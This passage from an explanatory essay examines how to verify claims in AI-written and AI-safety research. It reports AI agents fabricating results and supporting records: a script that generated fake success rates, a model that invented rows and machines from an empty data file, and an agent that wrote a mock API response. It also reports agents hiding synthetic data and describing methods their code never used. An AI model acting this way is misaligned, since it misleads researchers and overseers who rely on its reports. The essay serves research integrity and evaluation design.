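Li and Song report a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for BiCA and 70.3 ± 5.7% for a baseline in which only the AI system adapts. They give the effect size as 2.97. This is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread. A reader can recompute it, taking the ± figures as standard deviations from groups of equal size:

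d = (85.5 − 70.3) / √((4.5² + 5.7²) / 2) ≈ 2.96

The small difference from 2.97 is consistent with rounding. The reported relative improvement of 21.6% is also correct, and the recomputed effect sizes for the other three measures in the table are within about 0.03 of the published values. A reviewer who checked the statistics would find nothing wrong.

According to Chen and colleagues, however, the evaluation script generates random values around a preset success rate of 0.85 instead of counting successful attempts. This would explain why the arithmetic is correct. Software can calculate a correct average, standard deviation and effect size from numbers that no experiment produced, and the added noise produces realistic error bars.

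Chen and colleagues identify the paper only as submission 220 to Agents4Science, but the name BiCA, the figure of 85.5 ± 4.5% and the section that defines the success rate all match *Co-Alignment*. Submission 220 wasn't among the 30 papers the six experts checked, so the finding rests on the coding agent's report and on Chen and colleagues' decision to present it as a case study. Li and Song write that GPT and Claude drafted most of the code prototypes and that human researchers reviewed, debugged and validated all the code before the analysis.

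A very patient reader might have become suspicious without looking at the code. In an appendix, Li and Song list 15 variants of BiCA, each with one component or setting changed, with success rates from 3.1% to 15.6%. They describe 15.6% as the best result without explaining why it is 70 percentage points below the headline success rate. Shorter training runs could account for some of the gap, but Li and Song don't mention any.

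The appendix also gives the default test as 100 attempts for each of five random seeds, or 500 in total. Yet every success rate in the list is a multiple of 1/32, for example 0.0313, 0.0938 and 0.1563. These rates can't come from 500 attempts, which would give multiples of 0.002. They look like the results of 32 attempts. Only the script can show how the 85.5% came about, and this mismatch gives a reviewer a good reason to ask for it.

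### What agents do when the data are missing

FabScore examines finished papers, where it is hard to tell what led to a substitution. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) instead gave agents research tasks they couldn't complete honestly. The 33 tasks, in 11 categories, had obstacles such as an empty data file, a missing access key or a laboratory notebook with gaps, and the correct response was to acknowledge the problem. Seven models attempted each task once, making 231 runs.

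Human annotators judged 36 runs (15.6%) to be misconduct. The more widely quoted rate of 34.2% also includes runs with poor methods but no misconduct. The failures were concentrated in a few categories. A third of runs with missing data and a third of runs with an unusable tool ended in misconduct, but no model tuned on the test set or reported only its favourable metrics. Kimi 2.5 Pro failed 12 of 33 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed one.

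That one failure resembles the invented refusal scores. The task was to analyse vibration data from industrial equipment, but the file contained nine column headings and no rows. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave averages for them, named four machines that weren't in the file and drew up a maintenance schedule.

Some agents also generated false supporting records. Qwen3.5 didn't have the API key it needed to call a commercial model, so it wrote a mock response, with a plausible message identifier and usage statistics, and based its report on that. A provenance record that only stored the response would have preserved the fake. A stronger record would come from a system the agent can't write to, such as the model provider's log of the call.

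Yang and colleagues then tested whether their instructions were responsible. The original prompt forbade the agent from stopping because of errors, missing data or uncertainty. They ran the three missing-data tasks three times per model with these instructions and three times without them.

| | With pressure to finish | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Agent generated synthetic data | 36 of 63 runs | 35 of 63 runs |
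| Agent generated synthetic data and did not disclose it | 13 of 63 runs | 2 of 63 runs |

Removing the pressure made the agents much more open about synthetic data but had almost no effect on how often they generated it. Disclosure helps because a reader can then discount the result. But in a pipeline, it helps only if the next agent passes it on. Yang and colleagues found reports that stated a limitation in one section but left the conclusions in another unchanged.

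The paper's appendix contradicts its claim that all seven models generated synthetic data when data were missing. GPT-5.2 generated none in its nine runs under pressure or its nine runs without it. The other six models did so in every pressured run on two of the three tasks. The third task came with a week of real measurements, and no model invented data for it under pressure. So at least one current combination of model and prompt can avoid inventing data, and the behaviour depends a good deal on how much real data the task provides.

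The rates for individual categories are rough because each category has only three tasks. Yang and colleagues did the labelling themselves and didn't measure how often annotators agreed. They also used a single simple agent, without the extra reviewing agents that a system like FARS has.

### People with access to the logs

FARS is a useful test of what those extra steps achieve, because its builders published its failures too. Tang and colleagues report that in its first public run, FARS produced 166 papers in 417 hours at about $1,120 each. Thirteen were on AI safety and alignment, which wasn't one of the nine starting topics. The proposals, plans, code, logs and drafts are in a public repository.

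Tang and colleagues recruited volunteer reviewers, 55 of whom wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 papers. They used the rating scale of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, on which 6 is the threshold for acceptance. The average rating was 3.17, and nobody gave more than a 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, two averaged 6.

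The reviewers also had each paper's code, logs and raw output, with instructions to check the manuscript against them for eight kinds of integrity problem. They recorded a violation in 39 of the 140 papers, or 28%. A language model then sorted the comments in all 282 reviews by type:

| Problem | Reviews that describe it | Of these, reviews that recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design, such as an unfair comparison | 64 | 22 |
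| Contradictory numbers within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Methods or baselines that don't match the code or don't exist | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | 16 | 13 |

In the study by Tang and colleagues, reviewers who described an invented method usually also recorded a violation. But the table doesn't show how many invented methods went unnoticed, so it doesn't support the study's conclusion that reviewers reliably caught the most serious failures. The conclusion also calls for caution because the reviewers chose which papers to review, a language model helped with three quarters of the reviews, and two of the system's builders are listed as reviewers.

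The 28% and FabScore's results come from different samples and measure different things, which may explain why they seem to conflict. FabScore checks whether a number matches the code and the files. It verified 97.9% of the claims in its sample of FARS papers and found fabrications in only 3 of 30 papers. FARS is designed to make these numbers match. Before drafting, an agent links each main claim to its supporting experiment, and afterwards the system checks the numbers in the manuscript against the saved results. Even so, one paper reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points where the results file had 2.2.

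Human reviewers also looked at whether the experiments made sense, and 93% of them criticised the experiments, most often because the tests covered too few datasets or settings. If a paper accurately reports the result of an unfair comparison, FabScore will still verify it. FARS's low fabrication rate is good evidence that linking claims to files reduces misreported numbers, but not that the conclusions are right. Its newer models may also explain part of the low rate.

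### Invented citations

GPTZero found invented citations in about 1% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers it scanned. Its own table covers 53 papers, the number Fortune (2026) also gives, though some accounts give 51. Anyone can look up the entries in the table without access to a paper's code.

Some invented citations are easy to spot. The Decoder mentions a reference to work by "John Doe and Jane Smith" and a single paper with 15 invented citations. Others combine one real publication's title with another's author list, or expand an author's initials into the wrong name. NeurIPS treats invented citations as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance.

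An invented reference doesn't prove that an AI system did the research, since many people use language models only to tidy a bibliography. It also reveals little about the results. The Decoder points out that GPTZero didn't establish whether the papers contain invented facts, which would take far more work. Even if every reference in the refusal paper were real, the origin of its 94% would still be uncertain.

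### AI systems that do safety research

AI agents are starting to do safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, covers ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each problem on several benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

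The best methods significantly reduced the targeted problems. The gains carried over to a held-out benchmark, to audits of longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Such tests are a good defence against the errors described above. If an agent had hardcoded a better score, the improvement wouldn't appear on a benchmark it had never seen, unless it could alter that benchmark's scoring code.

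The comparison with people is weaker. The researchers gave 28 experienced colleagues up to eight hours each to devise a method in a single attempt, and these methods did worse than the agents' best. As with the jailbreak comparisons, this favours the agents because their best result came from many attempts. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that they weren't limited by a lack of good ideas on these problems.

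Agents did much worse when no benchmark defined success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the submissions' original authors, who graded the output, rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be too harsh on a different approach to their own question, but they are also unusually well placed to notice when a polished paper hasn't answered it. Kirgis and colleagues have put materials from the study on a public project page.

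*Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* argues that alignment research involves many tasks without clear criteria for success, where people find it hard to judge an agent's work. Agents could then produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. This is an argument about future systems, not a measurement, but the FARS reviews point to the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Software can compare a refusal rate with a score file, but judging whether the experiment was the right one still takes someone who understands the question.

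## Listing the claims and the evidence each one needs

Judging whether an experiment was the right one for a claim requires knowing exactly what the claim is. One sentence in an abstract can combine a measurement, an explanation of it and a verdict on whether the model is safe, each of which needs different evidence. A claim inventory is a numbered list that separates a paper's claims and gives the scope of each one and the evidence it needs.

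Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require an inventory from every paper that makes a safety claim about a frontier model. To show what one looks like, they invented a paper called "Constitutional Refusal Training Reduces CBRN Uplift on Frontier-7B Below Critical Capability Threshold". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and uplift is the extra help a model gives someone who is trying to make one. Constitutional training teaches a model to follow a set of written principles. The inventory lists three claims:

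- C1: After constitutional training, the model does not exceed a threshold called CCL-3, or medium uplift, on 2,400 private test prompts.
- C2: On a public set of CBRN prompts, the training changed the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, a difference of 23 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 19.4 to 26.7.
- C3: Ninety days of monitoring the deployed model suggest that incidents have not escalated.

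The original text of C2 mistakenly says that the training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%. This error is easier to spot when the claim is on its own line than when it is in a long results section.

### Five steps

Authors can build an inventory as follows:

1. Split the abstract, results and conclusion into statements that could each be true or false on their own.
2. Decide what type of claim each statement is, since different types need different evidence.
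3. Write a scope statement, which gives the model version, test environment and pipeline parts that the claim covers, and what remains uncertain.
4. Name the artifacts that someone would need to check the claim, and who can have access to them.
5. Compare the wording with this evidence, and weaken the wording wherever it goes further.

C2 contains at least three claims: the original model refused 71% of the prompts, the trained model refused 94%, and the training caused the difference. The third could be false even if the first two are true, for example if the developer also gave the trained model new standing instructions to be careful.

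The title needs splitting too. It says that refusal training reduced uplift to below the threshold, but C1 is only that uplift is below the threshold, and C2 is about refusals. The paper would need a fourth claim that compares uplift with and without the training.

For the second step, authors can use the Chain-of-Evidence standard from *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers developed it at Google for papers by automated research systems, but they say it applies equally to papers by people. The examples below adapt its four types to the refusal paper.

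| Type | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Earlier work found that this training reduces harmful answers | The cited work exists in a scholarly database and its content matches the description |
| Numerical | The trained model refused 94% of the prompts | A recorded output, such as a log or measurement, from which the number comes |
| Methodological | A judge model scored every answer against the rubric | The code that carries out this step |
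| Conclusion | The training raised the refusal rate by 23 points | Supporting numerical or methodological claims, and reasoning that a reader can check |

Listing the method separately from the number is useful because a reader who checks whether a judge model scored the answers would find a script that generated fake verdicts instead. Meng and colleagues chose these four types because current tools can check them, and left out claims such as qualitative observations, which need more expert judgement.

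### Measuring a model and calling it safe

Vishwarupe and colleagues add a distinction between descriptive claims, such as "The model refuses 94% of these prompts," and normative claims, such as "The model is safe enough to release." They classify a claim by how the paper uses the number, so the same 94% can be descriptive in one paper and normative in another. A claim is normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses it to argue for a deployment decision, to place the model above or below a threshold, or to show that safeguards are adequate.

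Calling a 94% rate "adequate" is a normative claim, so it needs an extra premise about what rate is adequate and why. The model passes if the authors required 90% but fails if they required 99%. Score files don't contain the required rate or the reason for it, so the inventory should record both, along with whether the authors chose the rate before they saw the result.

### How many prompts C2 needs

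C2 doesn't say how many prompts the authors used, but a reader can work it out. The interval from 19.4 to 26.7 extends about 3.65 points on either side of its centre. A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the standard error is about 1.86 points. If each model answered its own independent sample of n prompts, then

standard error = √((0.71 × 0.29 + 0.94 × 0.06) / n)

and therefore

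n = 0.262 / 0.0186² ≈ 760

A reviewer has to check this number against the artifact. The files should contain about 760 scores for each model. If they contain only 500, the interval should have been roughly 18.5 to 27.5.

The calculation changes if both models were tested on the same prompts, which is likely with a public benchmark. The required number of prompts then depends on how many went from refused to answered after training, and how many went from answered to refused. It is about 510 if none went from refused to answered, and about 860 if the original model refused every prompt that the trained model answered.

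A public set of prompts on one topic could easily be smaller than that. If so, the authors may have collected several answers to each prompt and counted every answer as a separate observation. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the correct interval would be wider than the one reported.

### Scope statements

In the scope statement, Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for four things:

- The system: which checkpoint or configuration the researchers tested.
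- The environment: an offline test, live deployment, or a protected copy of the live environment.
- The pipeline: which methods of drawing out the model's abilities, scoring steps, monitors and human checks were present.
- The uncertainty: how far test prompts differ from real use, how often the judge model errs, and whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

A group of government AI safety bodies gives similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, hosted by Canada's industry department (ISED). The guidance tells evaluators to state the purpose of a test, document the method, specify the configuration and report uncertainty.

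C1's scope statement describes an offline test of a launch candidate with its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to find out what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. But the test can't support the title's claim that refusal training reduced uplift, because the researchers had weakened the refusals.

According to the statement, nobody estimated the judge model's error rate either. Yet the invented review of C1 reports that the judge's verdict differed from that of most human raters on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and says the authors acknowledged this. If the same rate held for all 2,400 prompts, about 190 verdicts would be in doubt. Whether that matters depends on how close the model came to the threshold, which the public text doesn't give.

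### The proposal for NeurIPS

Two kinds of paper would need an inventory. The first makes a safety claim about a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, or 10²⁶, the threshold in California's SB-53. The second reports any test of CBRN uplift, autonomous cyberattacks, self-replication or strategic deception, regardless of the model's size or the result. Frontier-7B probably falls only in the second group. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (word or part of a word), so a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵.

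Vishwarupe and colleagues would add five questions to the author checklist.

| | Question | Guidance for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Does the paper make a frontier AI safety claim? | If not, skip the rest, but flag a "no" that looks wrong |
| S2 | Which disclosure tier applies to each claim, and why? | Require written reasons for any tier other than public |
| S3 | Have the authors provided the prompts, judge specification, rubric and version identifiers under that tier? | Treat an unexplained "no" as unsupported evidence |
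| S4 | What is the scope of each claim? | Ask for a revision if the scope is missing or vague |
| S5 | Does every numerical safety claim come with a confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty? | Recommend a revision if there is only a single figure |

The estimated time is minutes for S1 and several hours for a full inventory. The tiers in S2 determine who sees the evidence and how much the authors may conclude from it.

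| Tier | When it applies | Minimum evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (C2) | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, rubrics, data or a substitute, version identifiers and instructions for a rerun | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled (C1) | Release is risky but confidential review is feasible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary, reasons for redactions and a statement of what the reviewers examined | Strong but qualified conclusions |
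| Restricted (C3) | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and of why neither other tier is possible | Context only |

The main rule is that a claim must be no broader than reviewable evidence can support. C3 can stay in the paper as background, but the authors can't use it to argue that the model is safe to release. A paper whose main result depends on a restricted claim would not qualify as an empirical safety paper. The example includes no reason why auditors couldn't look at C3's monitoring records in confidence, although the restricted tier requires one.

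For C1, a panel would receive the full prompt set, the judge's instructions, the definition of the threshold, the score for each prompt and access to the checkpoint. It would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. In the example, the panel finds C1 adequately supported within its scope but asks the authors to state three limitations: they left the judge's errors out of the threshold calculation, did not test the model with software that lets it work as an agent, and did not check whether the model had recognised the test.

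The plan has three phases:

1. In the first year, NeurIPS adds the five questions, and ordinary reviewers check that the inventories and scope statements are present and coherent.
2. In the second year, a confidential panel of five to seven members reviews at most five papers. Outside institutions, such as national AI safety institutes, host the sensitive material.
3. In the third year, accepted papers carry a label: Publicly Reproducible, Confidentially Reviewed or Restricted Claim. Penalties range from a request for revision to rejection without review for authors who claim the controlled tier in bad faith. NeurIPS also invites two other large conferences, ICML and ICLR, to adopt the scheme.

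### Objections and replies

One objection is that the most important safety tests contain details too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that only experts need to see these details, and that medical ethics boards and people who handle software vulnerabilities already work this way. This is a good answer in principle, but the proposal gives the whole panel a total of 40 to 60 hours per paper. Reading C1's 2,400 answers at one minute each would take 40 hours, so a panel would have to rely on samples and on the authors' own records.

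Critics may also worry that the labs will capture the panel, since few people are qualified to serve on it and many have ties to developers. The proposal's safeguards are fixed terms, logged access and a ban on reviewing recent co-authors. Its main text limits membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of national institutes, but an appendix also admits staff of independent evaluators, provided that no single frontier developer supplies most of the evaluator's funding. That limit should be much lower. As written, it would let staff of an evaluator that gets 45% of its budget from one developer join the panel. They would have to withdraw from reviewing that developer's papers, but could still review those of its competitors.

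Another objection is that labs will publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that labs want the legitimacy of peer review, and that a lab's inability to meet even the controlled tier is informative. I find no measurement supporting the claim that labs want this legitimacy, and the paper's own evidence counts against it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview as their main example, but Anthropic disclosed it in its own reports, which NeurIPS has no power over. The rule would improve the papers that labs choose to submit, but would do little for the risk conclusions that Vishwarupe and colleagues consider most consequential.

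They also consider the objection that a test can't be reproducible in any useful sense if the deployed model faces different conditions. They reply that a scope statement at least makes the difference visible. That is true, but a reader who learns that nobody measured the difference still doesn't know how large it is.

### What NeurIPS has adopted

The NeurIPS (2026) author checklist has 16 questions, none of which covers frontier safety claims, disclosure tiers or scope statements. The proposal dates from the same year, so it had little chance of influencing that edition. The checklist's existing questions on claims and error bars overlap with the proposal, and under the guidelines, other researchers should have some way to reproduce or verify results from closed models.

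In its reviewing guidelines for the Evaluations and Datasets track, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to check which claims a dataset supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations. It allows restricted access to data in rare cases and requires a written justification when code for an analytical paper is withheld.

NeurIPS reviewers are more likely to see an inventory in the checklist than in the supplementary material. The conference asks them to use the checklist in their evaluation, but tells them in its main-track handbook that they don't have to read supplementary material (NeurIPS, 2026).

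### STREAM and company reports

A separate standard, STREAM, covers the company documents that a conference can't regulate. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it for model reports, which developers publish alongside new models, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria in six groups:

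- Threat relevance: what danger the test concerns, what result would rule it in or out, and an example question.
- Construction and scoring: the number and format of the questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods used to get the model's best performance.
- Performance: typical scores, uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions.
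- Baseline: how people performed on the test, or why a human comparison wouldn't make sense.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what would falsify it, expectations for future models, the time allowed for review before deployment, and any disagreements.

Under STREAM, a report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only its minimum, and otherwise nothing. Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing points if they give them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM rates only the reporting. A developer could describe a badly flawed test in full and score well, so a high score doesn't mean the model is safe.

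The criterion on ruling dangers in or out is especially useful for normative claims. In one of their examples, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has them, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. C1's public wording includes no such statement, so readers can't tell what result would have counted as crossing CCL-3.

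Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025. For each report, the table shows the highest number of criteria it at least partly met for any one test.

| Model | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
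| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the reports. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions.

These omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI's report gave both o3 and its predecessor, o1, a score of 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's developer later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of the original report would have missed this progress in a dangerous capability.

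All three analysts had helped write STREAM, though two of them scored most tests independently and the companies could dispute the results. The analysts chose reports that were already more detailed than most, so the industry as a whole would probably score lower. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the study provides a baseline but can't show whether the standard has changed what companies publish.

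### Safety cases

STREAM covers the details of each test, but a developer still has to explain how several tests add up to the conclusion that a model is safe. A safety case does this. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. The argument starts from one top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. A small one for Frontier-7B might look like this:

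- Top claim: as a public chatbot, Frontier-7B does not give its users uplift above CCL-3.
  - Sub-claim 1: the model stayed below the threshold in testing (C1).
    - Evidence: the score for each of the 2,400 prompts, the rubric and the definition of the threshold.
  - Sub-claim 2: the test would have exposed a more dangerous model.
    - Evidence: the elicitation method and the comparison of the judge with human raters.
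    - Missing: a check on whether the model recognised the test.
  - Sub-claim 3: the public chatbot is no more dangerous than the version in the test.
    - Evidence: the checkpoint's hash and a list of the chatbot's tools.
    - Missing: a measurement of how real use differs from the test.

The top claim depends on all three sub-claims. A reader who is 90% confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be about 73% confident that all three hold. The second and third warrant less confidence because evidence for them is missing, and more test prompts of the same kind would not strengthen either.

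C2 isn't in the tree because the researchers tested C1 with refusals relaxed, so the argument doesn't depend on the model refusing anything. If C1 were false, the developer would need a different argument, based on refusals and other safeguards, and a 94% refusal rate would support it only weakly. If each harmful request had an independent 6% chance of getting an answer, someone who made ten requests would have a 46% chance of getting at least one answer.

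## Linking each claim to the run that produced it

An inventory can list a score file for each model as the evidence needed for C2, the claim that training raised the refusal rate from 71% to 94%. But by the time the researchers write the paper, they may have a dozen such files from different checkpoints, rubrics and abandoned settings. Recording which file the 94% came from takes seconds when the run finishes but may be impossible a year later.

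### Six steps for authors

The procedure below adapts the guidance of security and privacy conferences to tests of language models.

1. Fix the versions. Before a run, authors commit the code, which gives that exact version a permanent identifier, and compute hashes of the prompts, the rubric and the checkpoints. PoPETs, the proceedings of a privacy symposium, tells authors in its 2027 call to name exact versions of the software they depend on, by hash if possible, because a label such as "latest" changes its meaning over time. The same goes for a judge model.
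2. Give every run an identifier. The script that starts a run creates a new folder each time and never overwrites an old one. Failed runs keep their folders too, so a reader can later count how many attempts came before the one in the paper.
3. Save the output for every item. Each prompt gets a row with its identifier, the model's response, the judge's raw reply and the verdict. If the judge returned nothing, the row records that.
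4. Generate the numbers. A script reads the score files and writes both the table and a short list of named values that the manuscript imports, so nobody types "94%" into the abstract. *Designing a Data Reproduction Artifact* recommends a single command for this, and its authors regenerate the rows of a table in one of their own papers that way.
5. Keep a table from claim to file to command. The row for C2 names the two score files and the command that turns them into 71% and 94%.
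6. Test everything on a clean machine. PoPETs suggests a fresh installation, or a friend.

The last step is easy to skip because everything already works on the authors' computer. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results Reproduced Badges* shows that artifacts can be hard to reuse even after a committee has reproduced their results. The researchers tried to reuse 97 artifacts that had earned the badge at two conferences. About 12% were impossible to find or lacked key components. Of the complete ones, 27% needed resources that are hard to obtain and 22% did not run within an hour. The remaining 43 artifacts, 44% of the original 97, had none of these problems.

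### The artifact appendix

At security conferences, the artifact appendix serves as a public version of the table from step 5. USENIX's *Submission instructions* for 2026 require one from authors who want the Functional or Reproduced badge. The appendix lists the paper's major claims, explains how to reproduce each one and, if possible, describes how to compare a new result with the published one. USENIX recommends at most three pages, and NDSS allows two for 2027.

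The layout is simple. In the template that USENIX published for 2024, authors number the claims C1, C2 and so on, number the experiments E1, E2 and so on, and write next to each claim which experiments prove it. Every experiment starts with its cost in brackets, for example "30 human-minutes + 1 compute-hour + 5GB disk", followed by preparation, execution and results. With invented costs and commands, the entry for C2 might look like this:

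Claim C2 is that the trained model refuses 94% of the public CBRN prompts and the original model refuses 71%. Two experiments support it. E1 recalculates these rates from saved verdicts. The evaluator builds the container and runs `make c2-saved`, which must give exactly 714 refusals out of 760 for the trained model and 539 for the original. This takes 5 minutes of the evaluator's time, 1 minute of compute and 1GB of disk. E2 generates and judges new responses. The evaluator downloads both checkpoints and the judge, then runs `make c2-full`. The expected difference between the two refusal rates is about 23 percentage points, and anything from 18 to 28 is acceptable. E2 takes 20 minutes of the evaluator's time, 2 hours of compute and 40GB of disk.

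The tolerance lines are an addition, since the template has no field for them. IEEE S&P, another major security conference, requires results "within an allowed tolerance" for 2027 but gives no number. PoPETs' rule of thumb is that a new result should fall within 5% of the reported value, although reviewers may also consider whether it agrees qualitatively.

For C2, the 5% rule is too loose for the 94% and too strict for the 23-point difference. For the 94%, it allows anything from 89.3% to 98.7%. With 760 prompts, the difference between two runs of the same model should have a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, so a rerun at 90% would pass despite being more than three standard deviations away. For the 23-point difference, the rule allows only 21.9 to 24.1 points. Random sampling can make that difference vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2.6 points, in which case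 a correct rerun would fail about two thirds of the time. The range in E2 is two standard deviations either way.

Neither experiment retrains the model, so neither can show that the training caused the difference. PoPETs requires authors to point out results that their artifact can't reproduce and explain why, and they should do so here. Retraining would often take too long for artifact evaluation. IEEE S&P's *Artifact Evaluation Process* for 2026 limits experiments to one day and asks for a justified smaller version of anything longer.

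### A trace record for C2

The appendix is based on the records of the runs. The values below are invented to fit C2's published figures, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Run | r041 | r042 |
| Start | 3 March 2026, 14:10 | 3 March 2026, 15:25 |
| Code commit | 8c1f2e7 | 8c1f2e7 |
| Container | 77d0… | 77d0… |
| Checkpoint | 0b77… | e93c… |
| Prompt file | 51ad…, 760 prompts | 51ad…, 760 prompts |
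| Settings | One response per prompt, temperature 0.7, seed 17 | One response per prompt, temperature 0.7, seed 17 |
| Judge and rubric | a4f2… and c618… | a4f2… and c618… |
| Response file | 19be…, 760 rows | d205…, 760 rows |
| Score file | 6f3a…, 760 rows | b81c…, 760 rows |
| Refusals | 539 (70.9%) | 714 (93.9%) |

A shorter record belongs to the claim:

| Field | C2 |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints in scope | 0b77… and e93c… |
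| Source scores | 6f3a… and b81c… |
| Command | `make c2-saved` |
| Output | Difference of 23.0 points, 95% interval 19.4 to 26.7 |
| Location in the paper | Abstract, main results table, conclusion |

The saved rows also answer a question that the paper alone leaves open, namely how many prompts changed sides. Suppose the original model answered 208 prompts that the trained model refused, and refused 33 that the trained model answered. The standard error of the difference is then

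√(208 + 33 − (208 − 33)² / 760) / 760 ≈ 1.86 points

which gives the published interval.

Suppose the researchers find a mistake in the rubric and judge the responses again in new runs. The trained model's refusals fall to 692, or 91%. They update the claim record but forget to regenerate the table, which still shows 94%. If the script writes the hashes of its source scores into every table it produces, the old table will still contain b81c…, while the source scores field in the claim record will contain a different hash. Software can check for this mismatch before each submission.

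A wrong checkpoint is harder to notice. A colleague might test a copy of the model from 500 training steps earlier that also happens to refuse 94% of the prompts. The numbers would look right, but the checkpoint hash in the run record wouldn't match the one in the claim's scope. This check works only if the script computes the hash from the weights it has loaded, because a hash copied from a settings file may not match the weights that were tested. Outsiders can't compute a hash for a model on a company's servers, so they have to rely on the version identifier that the company returns.

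Every hash still matches when a scoring script drops prompts. Suppose the judge fails on 38 long answers, all compliant, and the script skips them. The script then finds 679 refusals in 722 rows and reports a refusal rate of 94.0%, but the rate over all 760 prompts is 89.3%. Readers can detect this only by comparing the row counts, which are 760 in the prompt file and 722 in the score file.

### Binding claims during writing

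Authors who follow the six steps still write their sentences by hand, and can misdescribe a correct table. ScientistOne, the research system that Meng and colleagues built at Google and described in May 2026, attaches the evidence before it writes the prose. Its writing stage works as follows:

1. A language model reads the literature brief, the experimental log, the scores and the code, and drafts an outline. Every factual claim in the outline carries a tag that points to its evidence, such as a line in the log or an entry in a score file.
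2. Ordinary software checks the tags. The cited artifact has to exist, the headline score has to equal the score of the best run, and each baseline needs a source or the label "estimated".
3. A language model looks for problems that such checks can't catch, including contradictions, overclaiming and unfair baselines.
4. Another call to the model rewrites the outline, softening or deleting unsupported claims. The system goes through steps 2 to 4 at most twice, and abandons the paper if too few claims have support.
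5. The model writes the paper one section at a time from the corrected outline, again with tags.
6. A verifier checks the full draft, because paraphrasing and rounding can introduce new errors. A last pass corrects or removes the sentences that failed and strips out the tags.

The verifier checks each type of claim differently. It compares numbers with the log, converting units so that 0.94 matches 94%. For citations, it uses a language model to check whether the cited paper's abstract supports the sentence. For descriptions of the method, it measures how much the text overlaps with the relevant part of the log.

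Meng and colleagues summarise the result for numbers as a claim provenance rate:

claim provenance rate = numerical claims that match their tagged log entry / all numerical claims found

Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 claims (98.1%) matched. The researchers inspected the 12 failures and found at most two to four real mismatches. The rest were errors by the number-extraction software, which had, for example, mistaken the "80GB" in a graphics card's name for a result. The researchers put the corrected rate at about 99%.

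That is a good result, but it is easier to achieve than it sounds. The builders measured it on their own system, using the same verifier that had already decided which sentences could stay in the paper, so a high rate is close to guaranteed. The verifier also accepts any number within 5% of the logged one, so a paper could report a refusal rate of 98% when the log has 94%. And it accepts a match up to three lines away from the tagged line. If a log lists the refusal rates of several checkpoints on consecutive lines, a number from the wrong checkpoint can pass.

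The rate also doesn't cover descriptions of the method. One of the 15 papers presented a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" whose search was guided by a language model, but its code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. Vague praise such as "near-optimal" isn't covered either, because the verifier has no number to check it against. Meng and colleagues found that the papers an automated reviewer rejected tended to contain such phrases.

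### Tracing early or reconstructing later

Meng and colleagues conclude that systems that build the chain of evidence as they write produce more verifiable papers than systems that reconstruct it afterwards. Their audit of four other systems fits this conclusion, but those systems also differ from ScientistOne in how they search for literature, run experiments and divide the work. A proper test would compare ScientistOne with and without its tags.

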